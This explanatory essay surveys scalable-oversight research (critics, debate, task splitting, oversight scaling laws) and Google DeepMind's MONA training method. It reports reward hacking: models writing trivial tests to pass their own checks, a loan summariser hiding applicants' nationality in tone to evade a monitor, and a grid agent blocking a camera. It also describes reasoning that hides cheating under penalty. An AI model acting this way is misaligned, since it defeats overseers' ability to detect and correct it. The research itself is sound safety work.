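Christiano's own examples are mostly technical. In an online exchange in 2022, he wrote that there is "basically no question that recognizing good cryptosystems is easier than generating them". He thought the same of recognising attacks on cryptosystems, good formalisms, and good arguments that a formalism is inadequate. A critic answered with the example of AES, a widely used cipher. Cryptographers spent decades learning what makes a cipher weak, and the critic guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort as acquiring that knowledge. Even then, nobody had a proof that AES was secure. So judging a cipher may be quick only for someone who has already learned how. People have already learned how to judge most AI work in established fields, but they may not have done so in a new field.

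Wentworth and Christiano also disagree about how reliable a judge has to be. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. He wrote that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. He thought it was enough, when delegating work to AI, for cheating to have "a meaningful probability of being caught".

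He added that a judge can have help. It is very hard to show that a program has no security holes, but usually easy to check one that somebody claims to have found. Leike (2023) makes the same argument about bugs in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* and suggests having a second AI point them out. But another participant in the debate observed that a person can confirm and fix reported bugs indefinitely without learning that none are left.

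Leike's position is between the two. He distinguishes a strong version of the claim from a weaker one. In the strong version, people can tell all the good work from the bad, or at least never accept anything bad. In the weaker version, people with AI assistance are better at evaluating work than at producing it. He was generally optimistic about the weaker version and thought the strong one unlikely to be true, at least for research on alignment. He also noted that accepting bad work is a worse error than rejecting good work. A judge who rejects nine out of ten good designs can make up for it by asking the AI for ten times as many, but more designs don't help a judge who accepts bad ones and, as the table shows, can make things worse.

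The weaker version is enough to beat human work when mistakes do little harm and people find out about them. The company can try its winning enzyme in the factory and, if it is useless, go back to the other 99. Before releasing a microbe that nobody could recover, the company would need something close to the strong version. Leike himself worried about cases where people can't try things out. If a program might contain hidden malicious code, nobody should run it to see what happens, and he thought rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

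### Move 37

Go is a good test of the limits of human judgment because programs play it much better than people do and anyone can see who won. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder, is the standard example of a good idea that human judgment would have rejected.

Daniel Filan gives a different account in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025), an episode of his podcast on AI safety research. He was interviewing Lindner, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the paper on MONA, a method of training AIs only towards plans that their overseers approve of. Filan had gone back to the video of the game. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played the move. When he returned, he thought about it for a long time but gave no sign that he considered it a blunder. The commentators found the move unusual but seemed to understand it fairly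 well once they saw it. They didn't see why it was the best move, and Filan describes them as still somewhat sceptical.

If Filan is right, the move is a better example of the evaluation-generation gap than of its limits. Top players would not have come up with it, but they might well have approved it. Filan thinks a strong amateur would probably have rated it lower.

He considers some of the opening moves that Go programs introduced harder cases. They contradicted what players thought they knew, and a player may think such a move has an obvious refutation. But when the player tries the refutation, the program has an answer, and after two or three such attempts the original move looks much better. Filan says ten moves of lookahead are often enough, in a game that typically lasts about 200. A judge who can play out the consequences can therefore approve moves they would reject at a glance.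 The laboratory's physicists could do something similar with an accelerator design if they could simulate it.

Filan proposed an experiment to measure how far a Go program can surpass its judge. The judge would be another program that plays about as well as a 5-dan amateur, who is strong but far below professional level. The program in training would learn only from the judge's evaluation of each position, with no reward for winning. In a variant, the judge could look some moves ahead before evaluating a position. Lindner suggested that a team of experts could debate the moves, and thought that with a good enough judge a program might reach a "significantly superhuman level", though it would miss some exceptionally good moves.

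The experiment would be informative because the researchers could withhold the true result from the program during training and still use it to measure the program's strength. They could see whether strength rises with the judge's approval, and at what point it stops rising, or might even fall. Leike points out that very strong Go programs have simple exploits, and a program trained over millions of games to please a 5-dan judge could well find positions that the judge badly misreads. If lookahead corrected most of those misreadings, that would be good evidence for Christiano's side, at least in a game where both players can see the whole board.

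## How far can tools and teaching extend human judgment?

Making the biochemist a somewhat better judge would help her company more than giving her thousands of extra enzymes to choose from. Researchers have tried to improve human judgment mainly through scalable oversight, in which AI helps people while they are judging, and teaching, which passes on some of what an AI has learned so that people can judge better by themselves.

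Experimenters can measure whether help works if they know the right answers and the participants don't. Most use questions with known answers, in subjects the participants know little about, and compare how often participants are right with and without help. Many leave out the harder comparison with how often participants would have been right if they had simply copied the AI's answer.

### Critics

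A critic is an AI that lists possible flaws in a piece of work, which a person then checks. If the critic reports that one loop of the enzyme will unfold at 65°C, the biochemist only has to examine that loop. The method relies on her to recognise a real flaw once she knows where to look, to dismiss an invented one, and not to take a short list as proof that the enzyme is sound.

AI critics invent flaws often enough to matter. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises an early experiment from 2024, in which critics trained to review AI-written code caught more bugs than unaided people did. For bugs that occurred naturally in the AI's code, judges preferred the critics' reports to human ones 63% of the time. But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with a critic did this less often than the critic alone.

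An AI assistant similar to a critic has also helped people with routine legal work. When a defendant never answers a lawsuit, a court can enter a default judgment, but someone has to check that the claim meets a list of requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared reviewers with and without an AI assistant that cited the documents. In 204 paired comparisons, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and made reviews faster. Reviewers' confidence rose only slightly, and the rise could have been due to chance.

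The value critics add is harder to judge when nobody knows the right answer. The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence gave its reviewers and authors AI reviews alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 46.6% of the committee members who answered a survey thought the AI review had found concerns that a human reviewer would have struggled to catch. Slightly more, 49.4%, thought it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. These are opinions, and the committee members may have been wrong about which concerns were sound.

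If a critic's report is too hard to check, another critic can review it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 graduates and hard mathematics questions from Chinese school examinations. Working alone, the graduates got 44% right. They got 69% right when they could compare two AI answers, and 70% when they could also read two AI critiques of those answers. Adding critiques of those critiques lowered their score to 66%. The AI that wrote the answers got 63% right.

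The scores are consistent with a test of 64 questions, so the critiques added one correct answer and the further layer removed three. Nearly all of the gain came from seeing the AI's answers. On an English test with a smaller model, the critiques helped more, raising accuracy from 59% to 67%, but the further layer again undid some of the gain.

### Debate

In a debate, two copies of an AI defend opposite answers to a question. Each writes an argument, reads the other's and replies, usually for a few rounds. A judge who knows less than either of them reads the exchange and picks a winner.

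Debate relies on the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one debater says the enzyme will survive at 70°C because a certain chemical bond holds it together. If the bond isn't there, the opponent can say so, and the biochemist can settle the matter by checking for that bond, without understanding the whole design. But she must be able to settle whichever point the dispute comes down to, and debate won't work if some kinds of false argument reliably appeal to her.

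*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test, which involved 507 people spread over five versions of the experiment. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and each had two possible answers. About half the participants started with a false belief about their subject. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

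Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which the experimenters told to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to show that the adviser helped or hurt.

Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so most of the improvement from debate came from correcting people's false beliefs, and only a little took them beyond chance. Pooling the verdicts helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. A company could therefore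 act on the confident verdicts and send the rest back, if it was willing to leave many questions unsettled.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar pattern for a subject people have strong opinions about. Their 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical, assessed factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it nearly unchanged, from 61.4% to 60.0%. But judges who began with the right answer gave it up about half the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

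Rahman and colleagues also measured how well the judges' confidence matched their accuracy, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between how sure someone was and whether they were right, so lower is better. Someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debates, scoring 0.231, but worse after talking to one adviser, scoring 0.335.

These comparisons overstate the benefit of debate, though, because a real AI adviser isn't wrong half the time. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue that debate should instead be compared with an AI that gives its own best answer. They knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern leading model in which any method of scalable oversight had outperformed such an AI. Carro and colleagues' experiment didn't test this either, because their adviser also argued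 for assigned answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also note that earlier debates helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and didn't consistently help otherwise.

Another limitation is that the debaters were ordinary models instructed to argue a side. Training by debate would reward them for persuading the judge, which would give them a chance to find the judge's weaknesses. Early evidence is mixed. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which training by debate reduced reward hacking, and another in which it improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

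The judge in such training would usually be an AI, because people are too slow. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's score from 85% to 90%, but most other AI judges did not improve significantly, and one small model fell from 72% to below 50%. We therefore can't predict from the human result whether an AI judge would benefit.

### Splitting the task

The third kind of help divides work that is too big to judge into parts small enough to judge. For example, a claim might be that a certain trade agreement is a treaty, extends world trading rules to services, and includes every member of the World Trade Organization. An AI can separate this into three statements and find documents on each. A person then checks the statements, and the whole claim is true only if all three are.

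Splitting work into parts for people to evaluate assumes that they can judge each part without seeing the rest, and that their judgments of the parts are enough to judge the whole. It also relies on whoever splits the work, usually an AI, to leave nothing out.

He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, gave 233 people claims like that one to judge with an AI's advice. Working through the parts made them no more accurate overall than judging the whole claim at once, but it did help when the AI's advice was misleading, which is when an overseer most needs help. When the researchers also asked people to consider how useful each document was, performance got worse, probably because the extra question overloaded them.

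Whether splitting a question into parts helps depends heavily on the task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, divided questions into parts, answered each part, and passed the parts it was unsure of to a person. It then combined all the answers. Accuracy was higher than that of people working unaided by 10 points on questions that need web searches, 18 on very hard academic questions and 25 on questions about long texts. The samples were small, with about 15 questions in the academic set and 30 in each of the others.

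Splitting the task did not help on three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues think the model divided each conversation by topic, when the judge needed to know whether somebody in it was lying. A lie may be visible only when two statements are compared, so a judge who sees them separately will miss it. Bowkis and colleagues raise the related problem that neither splitting nor debate has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that share a hidden error.

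### Catching the AI's mistakes

People can become more accurate just by copying the AI's good answers, but an overseer has to notice when the AI is wrong, which is harder.

Xu and colleagues' other method showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. On questions where the AI was unsure, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. But they had mostly learned to agree with the AI. Their accuracy rose by 17 points on the questions it had got right, and by a statistically insignificant five points on those it had got wrong.

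Recchia and colleagues found that people who question an AI can do worse than if they had copied its answers. They gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always. On their own, people were right about 56% of the time. After questioning the AI, they were right 71% of the time, but the AI alone scored 75%. Half of them had also read AI-written arguments for both answers. The arguments made no significant difference overall, though they helped on the questions the AI had got wrong.

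One possible explanation is that people had only about seven minutes per question and could not look anything up. So in a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its argument. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. People with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%. The AI was again right 75% of the time.

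Participants nevertheless became more confident in the AI's answers after doing their research, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in an answer whenever they found support for anything the AI had said along the way. In the Lojban questions, for instance, someone could easily look up four words, find that the AI had translated them all correctly, and become more confident in its wrong translation of the sentence.

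Ten more people answered the same questions without AI and also scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the result casts some doubt on the assumption that showing the judge more of the AI's thinking can do no harm.

The AIs in those experiments were already old at the time, and experts thought only about 40% of the suggested searches were useful. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, used a purpose-built fact-checking model and got a more encouraging result. It compared nine kinds of help for people fact-checking sentences written by Google's Gemini, concentrating on 280 that the fact-checking model was unsure about. People without help judged 69.3% of these correctly. Showing them a page of search results and quotations, without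 the AI's opinion, raised accuracy to 73.3% and was the only kind of help that made a significant improvement.

People who saw the AI's verdict with its reasoning did much better when it was right and much worse when it was wrong, so there was no significant gain overall. A one-round debate didn't help either, and people may have ignored it. The evidence page worked because it helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The best system let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to groups of people with the evidence page. This system was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

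This suggests that the biochemist should ask the AI for its measurements and sources first, and for its opinion of the enzyme later or not at all.

### A wider gap

All of these judges were fairly close to the AI in ability, at least on the questions they faced. As AI improves, there are fewer mistakes that people can catch. On Xu and colleagues' full set of questions, GPT-5-mini was right 69% of the time and the majority human answer was right 50% of the time. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for when to trust the human could have raised accuracy above the AI's by no more than nine percentage points.

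In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well oversight works as the gap in ability between overseer and overseen widens. They used AIs in both roles and rated them with the Elo system used in chess, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. Each AI had separate ratings for general ability, overseeing others, and getting past an overseer.

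"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often an overseer would succeed against an AI 400 Elo points above it in general ability, using four games. One was a debate before a judge. In the others, the overseer had to find a secret killer in the party game Mafia, spot a flaw hidden in a program, or stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, where guessing would give 50%, and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games.

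Those estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted AI checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then checks the next. A chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 59% of the time.

A point in debate's favour is that stronger debaters were no better at winning over the judge, while stronger judges reached the truth more often. If that holds, the judge's ability is a bigger concern than the debaters' cleverness. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the stronger judges may have already known more of the answers without being better at following a debate.

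No people took part in these games, and nobody knows where a human expert with a week to think would fall on the same scale. The results are best read as a warning that help may work across a small gap but not across a large one.

### Teaching the judge

If the judge's ability matters that much, it may be better to improve it directly. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of fact-checkers, practice had raised unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. That is nearly twice the earlier gain from the evidence page on the harder sentences. The evidence page no longer helped these more experienced people, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

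People can also learn from an AI that is far better than they are. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess concepts found its move nearly twice as often afterwards, a large gain from a short course of examples. But these players, among the best in history, still missed its move more than half the time.

Go has a much longer record. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a strong Go program to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. The moves became significantly better after programs surpassed people. Players also tried more previously unrecorded moves, and those moves became more closely associated with good play. Professionals are still well behind the programs because the programs have kept improving too.

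These results probably understate how much teaching helps an overseer, because a person who can't find a move may still be able to judge it. But chess and Go players can test what they have learned by playing a game. If the AI taught the biochemist a new principle of enzyme design, she could test it in the lab. In a subject without such tests, a student would have trouble telling a deep idea from an appealing mistake, and might become a worse judge than before.

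### Reasoning that nobody can read

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and judges could lose this evidence even as researchers look for ways to give them more help. If the reasoning shows that the AI tuned an enzyme design to one assay, the biochemist knows not to rely on that assay. The reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, but it sometimes reveals a problem that the finished design doesn't.

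Training doesn't necessarily keep a model's written reasoning readable. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing pushes the model to write in a way that people can follow. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, for example, was hard to read.

If a model solves a hard problem without writing anything down, people have no notes to check. A biochemist judging an enzyme the model designed would have only the design, though she could still test the enzyme in a beaker. When nobody can test the work safely, the notes may be the best evidence a judge has, so losing them would matter more.

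Developers could also accidentally make the written reasoning less informative. Suppose a company wants its AI to stop tuning enzymes to one assay, so it penalises the AI whenever its notes mention this. The AI can avoid the penalty by continuing the tuning but not mentioning it. Anyone who judged the AI by its notes would then think the problem was solved.

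## How can training keep an AI to plans its overseers understand?

Punishing an AI for what it writes in its notes can only deter behaviour that somebody notices. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method for cases where overseers may not notice. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed it and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Critics, debate and other help for overseers are meant to widen the range of strategies that human experts can understand. MONA leaves that range as it is and is meant to remove any reward for using strategies outside it.

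The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because training never rewards an action for what actually happens later. The approval is non-myopic because an overseer rates each action by how useful they expect it to be later. An AI trained this way can still learn long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer. Christiano's Arthur similarly chose actions by how highly Hugh would rate them, and MONA makes that idea precise enough to test.

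### The two objectives

Reinforcement learning divides a task into steps. At step *t*, the agent is in a state *s*ₜ, which might be a half-finished program, and takes an action *a*ₜ. It picks the action using a rule called a policy, and training adjusts the policy. The action earns a reward, *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and leads to the next state, *s*ₜ₊₁. Ordinary training looks for the policy whose action at each step gives the highest expected value of

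*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + *γ* *r*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁) + *γ*² *r*(*s*ₜ₊₂, *a*ₜ₊₂) + …

The sum continues to the final step, *T*. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because the sum includes later rewards, training reinforces an action that earns little now if it leads to enough reward later.

MONA looks for the policy whose action gives the highest value of

*r*ᴵ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

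Here *r*ᴵ is the instantaneous reward for what the action achieves immediately, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, which estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The formula includes nothing that happens from step *t* + 1 onwards.

Suppose an AI has to write tests for a program and then write the program. The overseer approves of good tests slightly more than trivial ones, but a program can pass trivial tests much more easily. With invented numbers and no discounting (*γ* = 1), the choice looks like this:

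| Tests the AI writes | Approval now | Reward for the program later | Total in ordinary training | What counts under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Good | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training gives the trivial tests a higher total reward than the good ones, 1.6 to 1.3. Discounting the later reward doesn't change this unless *γ* is below 0.4. Under MONA, the trivial tests earn only 0.6 and the good tests earn 0.8, so the AI learns to write the good tests. When it then writes the program, MONA trains it to pass the tests it wrote, which by then are good ones.

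The overseer in this example never worked out that trivial tests were the first half of a cheat, and only had to rate them slightly lower than the alternative. If the overseer had given trivial tests a score of 0.9, MONA would have taught the AI to write them.

Farquhar and colleagues state the general point as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if it could get a higher score by controlling it directly. In a diagram with arrows from each action to whatever it affects, an incentive exists wherever a chain of arrows runs from the action, through the thing in question, to some part of the agent's score. In ordinary training, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to step *T*, and every reward along the way counts toward the score. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all of those states and rewards.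 Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the state its action directly produces, the instantaneous reward and the approval.

Because approval is on that list, the agent still gains from making a bad action look good, but not from making the overseer easier to fool in the future.

People sometimes confuse MONA with process supervision, which means giving an AI feedback on each step of its work as well as on the result. Lindner told Filan that the MONA project began as a study of process supervision, and that some people had used the term for exactly what MONA does. By 2025 the term usually meant rewarding each step and then training the AI to maximise the total. In the table, an AI trained that way gets feedback on the tests but still writes trivial ones, because later reward outweighs the 0.2 it loses on the first step.

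An AI trained to be myopic can still outperform its overseer. Suppose the overseer is an expert who can say exactly how much reward they would expect to earn if they took over after the AI's action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI perfectly trained on this approval does at least as well as the expert from every starting point, because it always takes the action that would leave the expert in the best position. The expert might not have found that action alone. If the approval perfectly reflects the best possible continuation, MONA finds the best possible policy. No real overseer is that accurate, but the proof shows that the AI can beat an overseer who is good only at judging positions.

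### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks they designed to invite multi-step reward hacking. They gave both methods the same rewards in the main comparisons, so the methods differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

The coding task resembled the example in the table. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model now several generations old, read a problem, such as deciding whether a triangle is isosceles, and wrote ten tests. A second copy graded the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The first copy then wrote a program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed. The model was already good at problems like these, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement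 during training.

Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary models earned high rewards, but their programs did poorly on separate, thorough tests. These models had learned to cheat by writing easy tests, for instance testing a counting function only on an empty list and then writing a program that always returns zero. The MONA models earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. They also tried cheating during training, but the easy tests earned them no extra reward, so they didn't learn to do it.

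Filan asked Lindner why the easy tests didn't earn as much approval as the good ones, since they were also correct. Lindner conceded that if the marker had looked only at correctness, training would not have favoured either kind. He thought the marker had probably given more thorough tests higher marks without being told to, and argued that a person would also find ten near-identical tests odd. This seems plausible, but it qualifies the claim that MONA works even when overseers can't detect the hacking. They don't have to recognise the cheat, but its first step has to look at least slightly worse to them than honest work. The experiment can't show how often it would if a much more capable AI devised the cheat.

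In the loan task, the same model summarised an invented loan application and then decided whether to accept it from that summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model gained a point for each right decision and lost a point for each wrong one, so it could average at most about 0.4 points if it ignored nationality.

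The MONA models scored about that much. The ordinary models scored well above it, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary models' performance dropped sharply, while the MONA models' barely changed. The ordinary models had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, one applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary was positive about her "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was listed as Welsh, but negative about how little disposable income she had when she was listed as English.

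In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded more for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. An AI can therefore learn to conceal its reasons even if nobody has ever punished it for stating them, so avoiding penalties on an AI's notes may not be enough to keep them honest.

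The last task used a small grid, where the researchers could study longer plans. An agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitored the hole, and the game ended when it detected a box going in. The agent gained 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each move, so it could score higher by blocking the camera with one box, pushing in the other, and then pushing in the first. The researchers based approval on the future reward that a well-behaved agent would expect to earn from each position. Blocking the camera earned little approval because a well-behaved agent would never take advantage of the blocked camera to push in both boxes.

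With MONA, the agent pushed in one box. As the researchers let training look further ahead, the agent eventually began blocking the camera. When they added random errors to the approval, training had to look further ahead before the agent could do the task at all, but there was still a range in which it did the task without cheating. Lindner told Filan he was surprised by how little the errors hurt, but said that random errors were fairly harmless and that systematic ones could be worse. People's errors are often systematic, as when customers all overlooked the missing hose on an air conditioner.

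The researchers also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it learned to stop. This is evidence that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the cheat.

### Approval that depends on results

An overseer might want to see how an action turns out before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They passed each summary to a separate decision-making model, which training did not change, and used the result of its decision as the approval for the summary. The hacking returned, even though training was still myopic. The summariser learned to hint at nationality through its tone, and the decision-maker responded to the hints.

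The overseer therefore has to base approval on whether an action seems good, without seeing what it led to. They can still ask the AI to explain itself, or spend months researching the likely consequences. The polyester company could also still use its assay. If the assay result comes back in the same step in which the AI proposes an enzyme, it counts as an instantaneous reward. But if the AI chose the assay in an earlier step, the company shouldn't reward that choice according to how well the enzyme later scored, because the AI would then learn to choose easy assays.

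Approval can range from pure judgment to pure results, and Farquhar and colleagues rank the many options roughly by safety. The safest is for overseers to ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves, but this is very restrictive because they have to be able to carry out the rest of the plan. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for overseers to predict how useful the action will be if the AI carries on, which is how approval worked in the paper's main experiments. Handing the prediction to a more powerful forecaster is riskier, and running a simulation and approving whatever does well in it is riskier still. Waiting for the real outcome and rewarding each step accordingly is ordinary reinforcement learning.

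An accurate forecast can still be a problem because it may not show how the predicted result comes about. Suppose the overseer in the loan task consults a prediction market, where people bet on how well each summary will score. Some traders notice the nationality hidden in a summary and bet that it will score high. The overseer sees the high price, approves the summary, and reinforces the hack without knowing about it.

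Filan pointed out that the danger comes from an overseer who foresees a plan's good result but misses its bad method. An overseer who knows very little doesn't see that the plan will score well, so has no reason to approve it, while one who knows a great deal sees how it will score well and objects. Lindner thought the dangerous case was unlikely when a person imagines what will happen next, but he agreed that a prediction market could produce it. Filan's other example was an AI that sets up a company or writes another program to pursue a goal. The overseer may correctly expect the goal to be met without knowing how. Lindner said he had no general solution for choosing an approval signal that avoids this problem.

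The laboratory with two accelerator designs faces the same difficulty. Its physicists might approve the design they can't follow if a reliable forecaster says it will work. If they then train the AI on that approval, they are rewarding it for a plan they don't understand. Similarly, when a judge can play out a strange Go move, the judge's approval depends partly on results. This is fairly harmless in Go, but it could be harmful when the score at the end of the simulation can be manipulated.

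In practice, people would be too slow to approve every action, so a developer would probably train a model to predict their approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried a simple version of this on the camera grid. Heath first checked the original team's released data. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of games, while those trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Because these figures come from the original team's training runs, Heath checked the published result but did not independently replicate it, though Heath did rerun a simpler version of the experiment.

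Heath then replaced the ideal approval with approval from two small models. One estimated how likely an action was to be part of the intended behaviour, the other estimated how likely it was to be part of the cheat, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns that an agent that fails at almost everything has no chance to cheat. The run also lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. More training might have produced a competent agent or brought the cheating back.

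Training an approval model to recognise cheating also requires examples of cheating, but MONA is most useful when nobody can supply them.

### How long a step should be

MONA offers no protection against a hack that takes only one step. In the coding task, a model could write good tests and then a program that listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. MONA also does not prevent flattery like GPT-4o's, because ordinary training on people's ratings of chatbot replies usually optimises one reply at a time, which is already close to MONA.

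Farquhar and colleagues argue that one-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent. In a single action, an AI has fewer ways to mislead people and less opportunity to tamper with the tools they use to check it or to lead them into a situation they have never seen. But this depends on what counts as a single action. If the polyester company treats a whole year of enzyme research as one step, the AI could carry out almost any hack within that step.

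Lindner advised Filan to choose the longest step in which the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. A developer might let an AI work for an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. Better oversight would allow longer steps. For a system far more capable than people, the safe length might be very short, and nobody knows how short. Some actions stay dangerous however finely a developer divides the work. Releasing the company's microbe into a landfill, for example, is a single action, so overseers have to decide correctly whether to approve it.

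A developer can also compromise between MONA and ordinary training by counting the rewards for the next few steps and using approval for everything after them. Looking further ahead usually makes an agent more capable and gives it more opportunities to hack, but neither is certain. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path, which is worth 91 in total. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second path, which is worth −91. Farquhar and colleagues offer no general guarantee that MONA prevents multi-step hacking, partly because of examples like this one.

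### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued against myopic training in a 2020 essay. As Filan summarises the argument, an overseer who approves an action by imagining where it leads can be fooled by the outcome they imagine. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and a person reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest. The book will be propaganda in favour of AI, but the person either finds the imagined book persuasive or thinks only about how well it will sell. They approve the paragraph, and myopic training reinforces the first step of a long and harmful plan.

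Lindner accepted that a policy of this kind could earn the highest possible approval, but replied that training is unlikely to find it. Training improves an AI through many small changes, and it would have to find by chance early steps that people like and that also lead towards the harmful plan. He thought Ngo's argument starts from an AI already planning against its overseers and leaves out how training would have produced one.

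Filan wasn't fully convinced, and invented a case in which small changes would be enough to make MONA fail. An AI designs chemicals, and one of them happens to make people slightly woozy and cheerful. The overseer imagines taking it, foresees giving it a thumbs-up, and so approves of it now. The next version is a little stronger. Lindner agreed that MONA would fail in this case, because the expected outcome influences the approval, and said the question was how often such cases would occur.

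Ngo seems right about what the best-scoring policy might be, and Lindner's reply depends on training never getting close to it. It didn't in the experiments, but they used a small model and a toy grid. Lindner suspected that harder training might produce some hidden messages in the loan task even with MONA. A summary might accidentally differ slightly between Welsh and English applicants, and MONA rewards the model for using that difference when it makes its decision. He expected this to be much less likely when a hack requires passing along more than one fact.

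The control-incentive theorem covers only what training rewards, so an AI could also cause the same harm by pursuing aims it picked up elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers give a model a persistent character, that character might pursue long-term hacks that MONA did not encourage.

### What MONA gives up

Agents trained with MONA should not learn harmful strategies that people can't understand, but Farquhar and colleagues admit that "they will also not learn incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good". The researchers think AlphaGo's 37th move would have been difficult, if not impossible, to reach this way. MONA will also nearly always score worse than ordinary training on the measured reward, because it doesn't try to maximise the total reward. Where the reward is accurate, a lower score means worse performance, but in the coding task the reward was faulty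 and the MONA models wrote better programs.

MONA also requires more work from overseers. In ordinary training, a developer can wait to see whether a business plan makes money and let the training algorithm determine which decisions helped. With MONA, somebody has to judge each decision in advance. Lindner told Filan that collecting this approval would probably take more resources than the simpler training saves. He was still optimistic about the method and thought an AI trained on his judgments of research proposals could become much better at research than he is.

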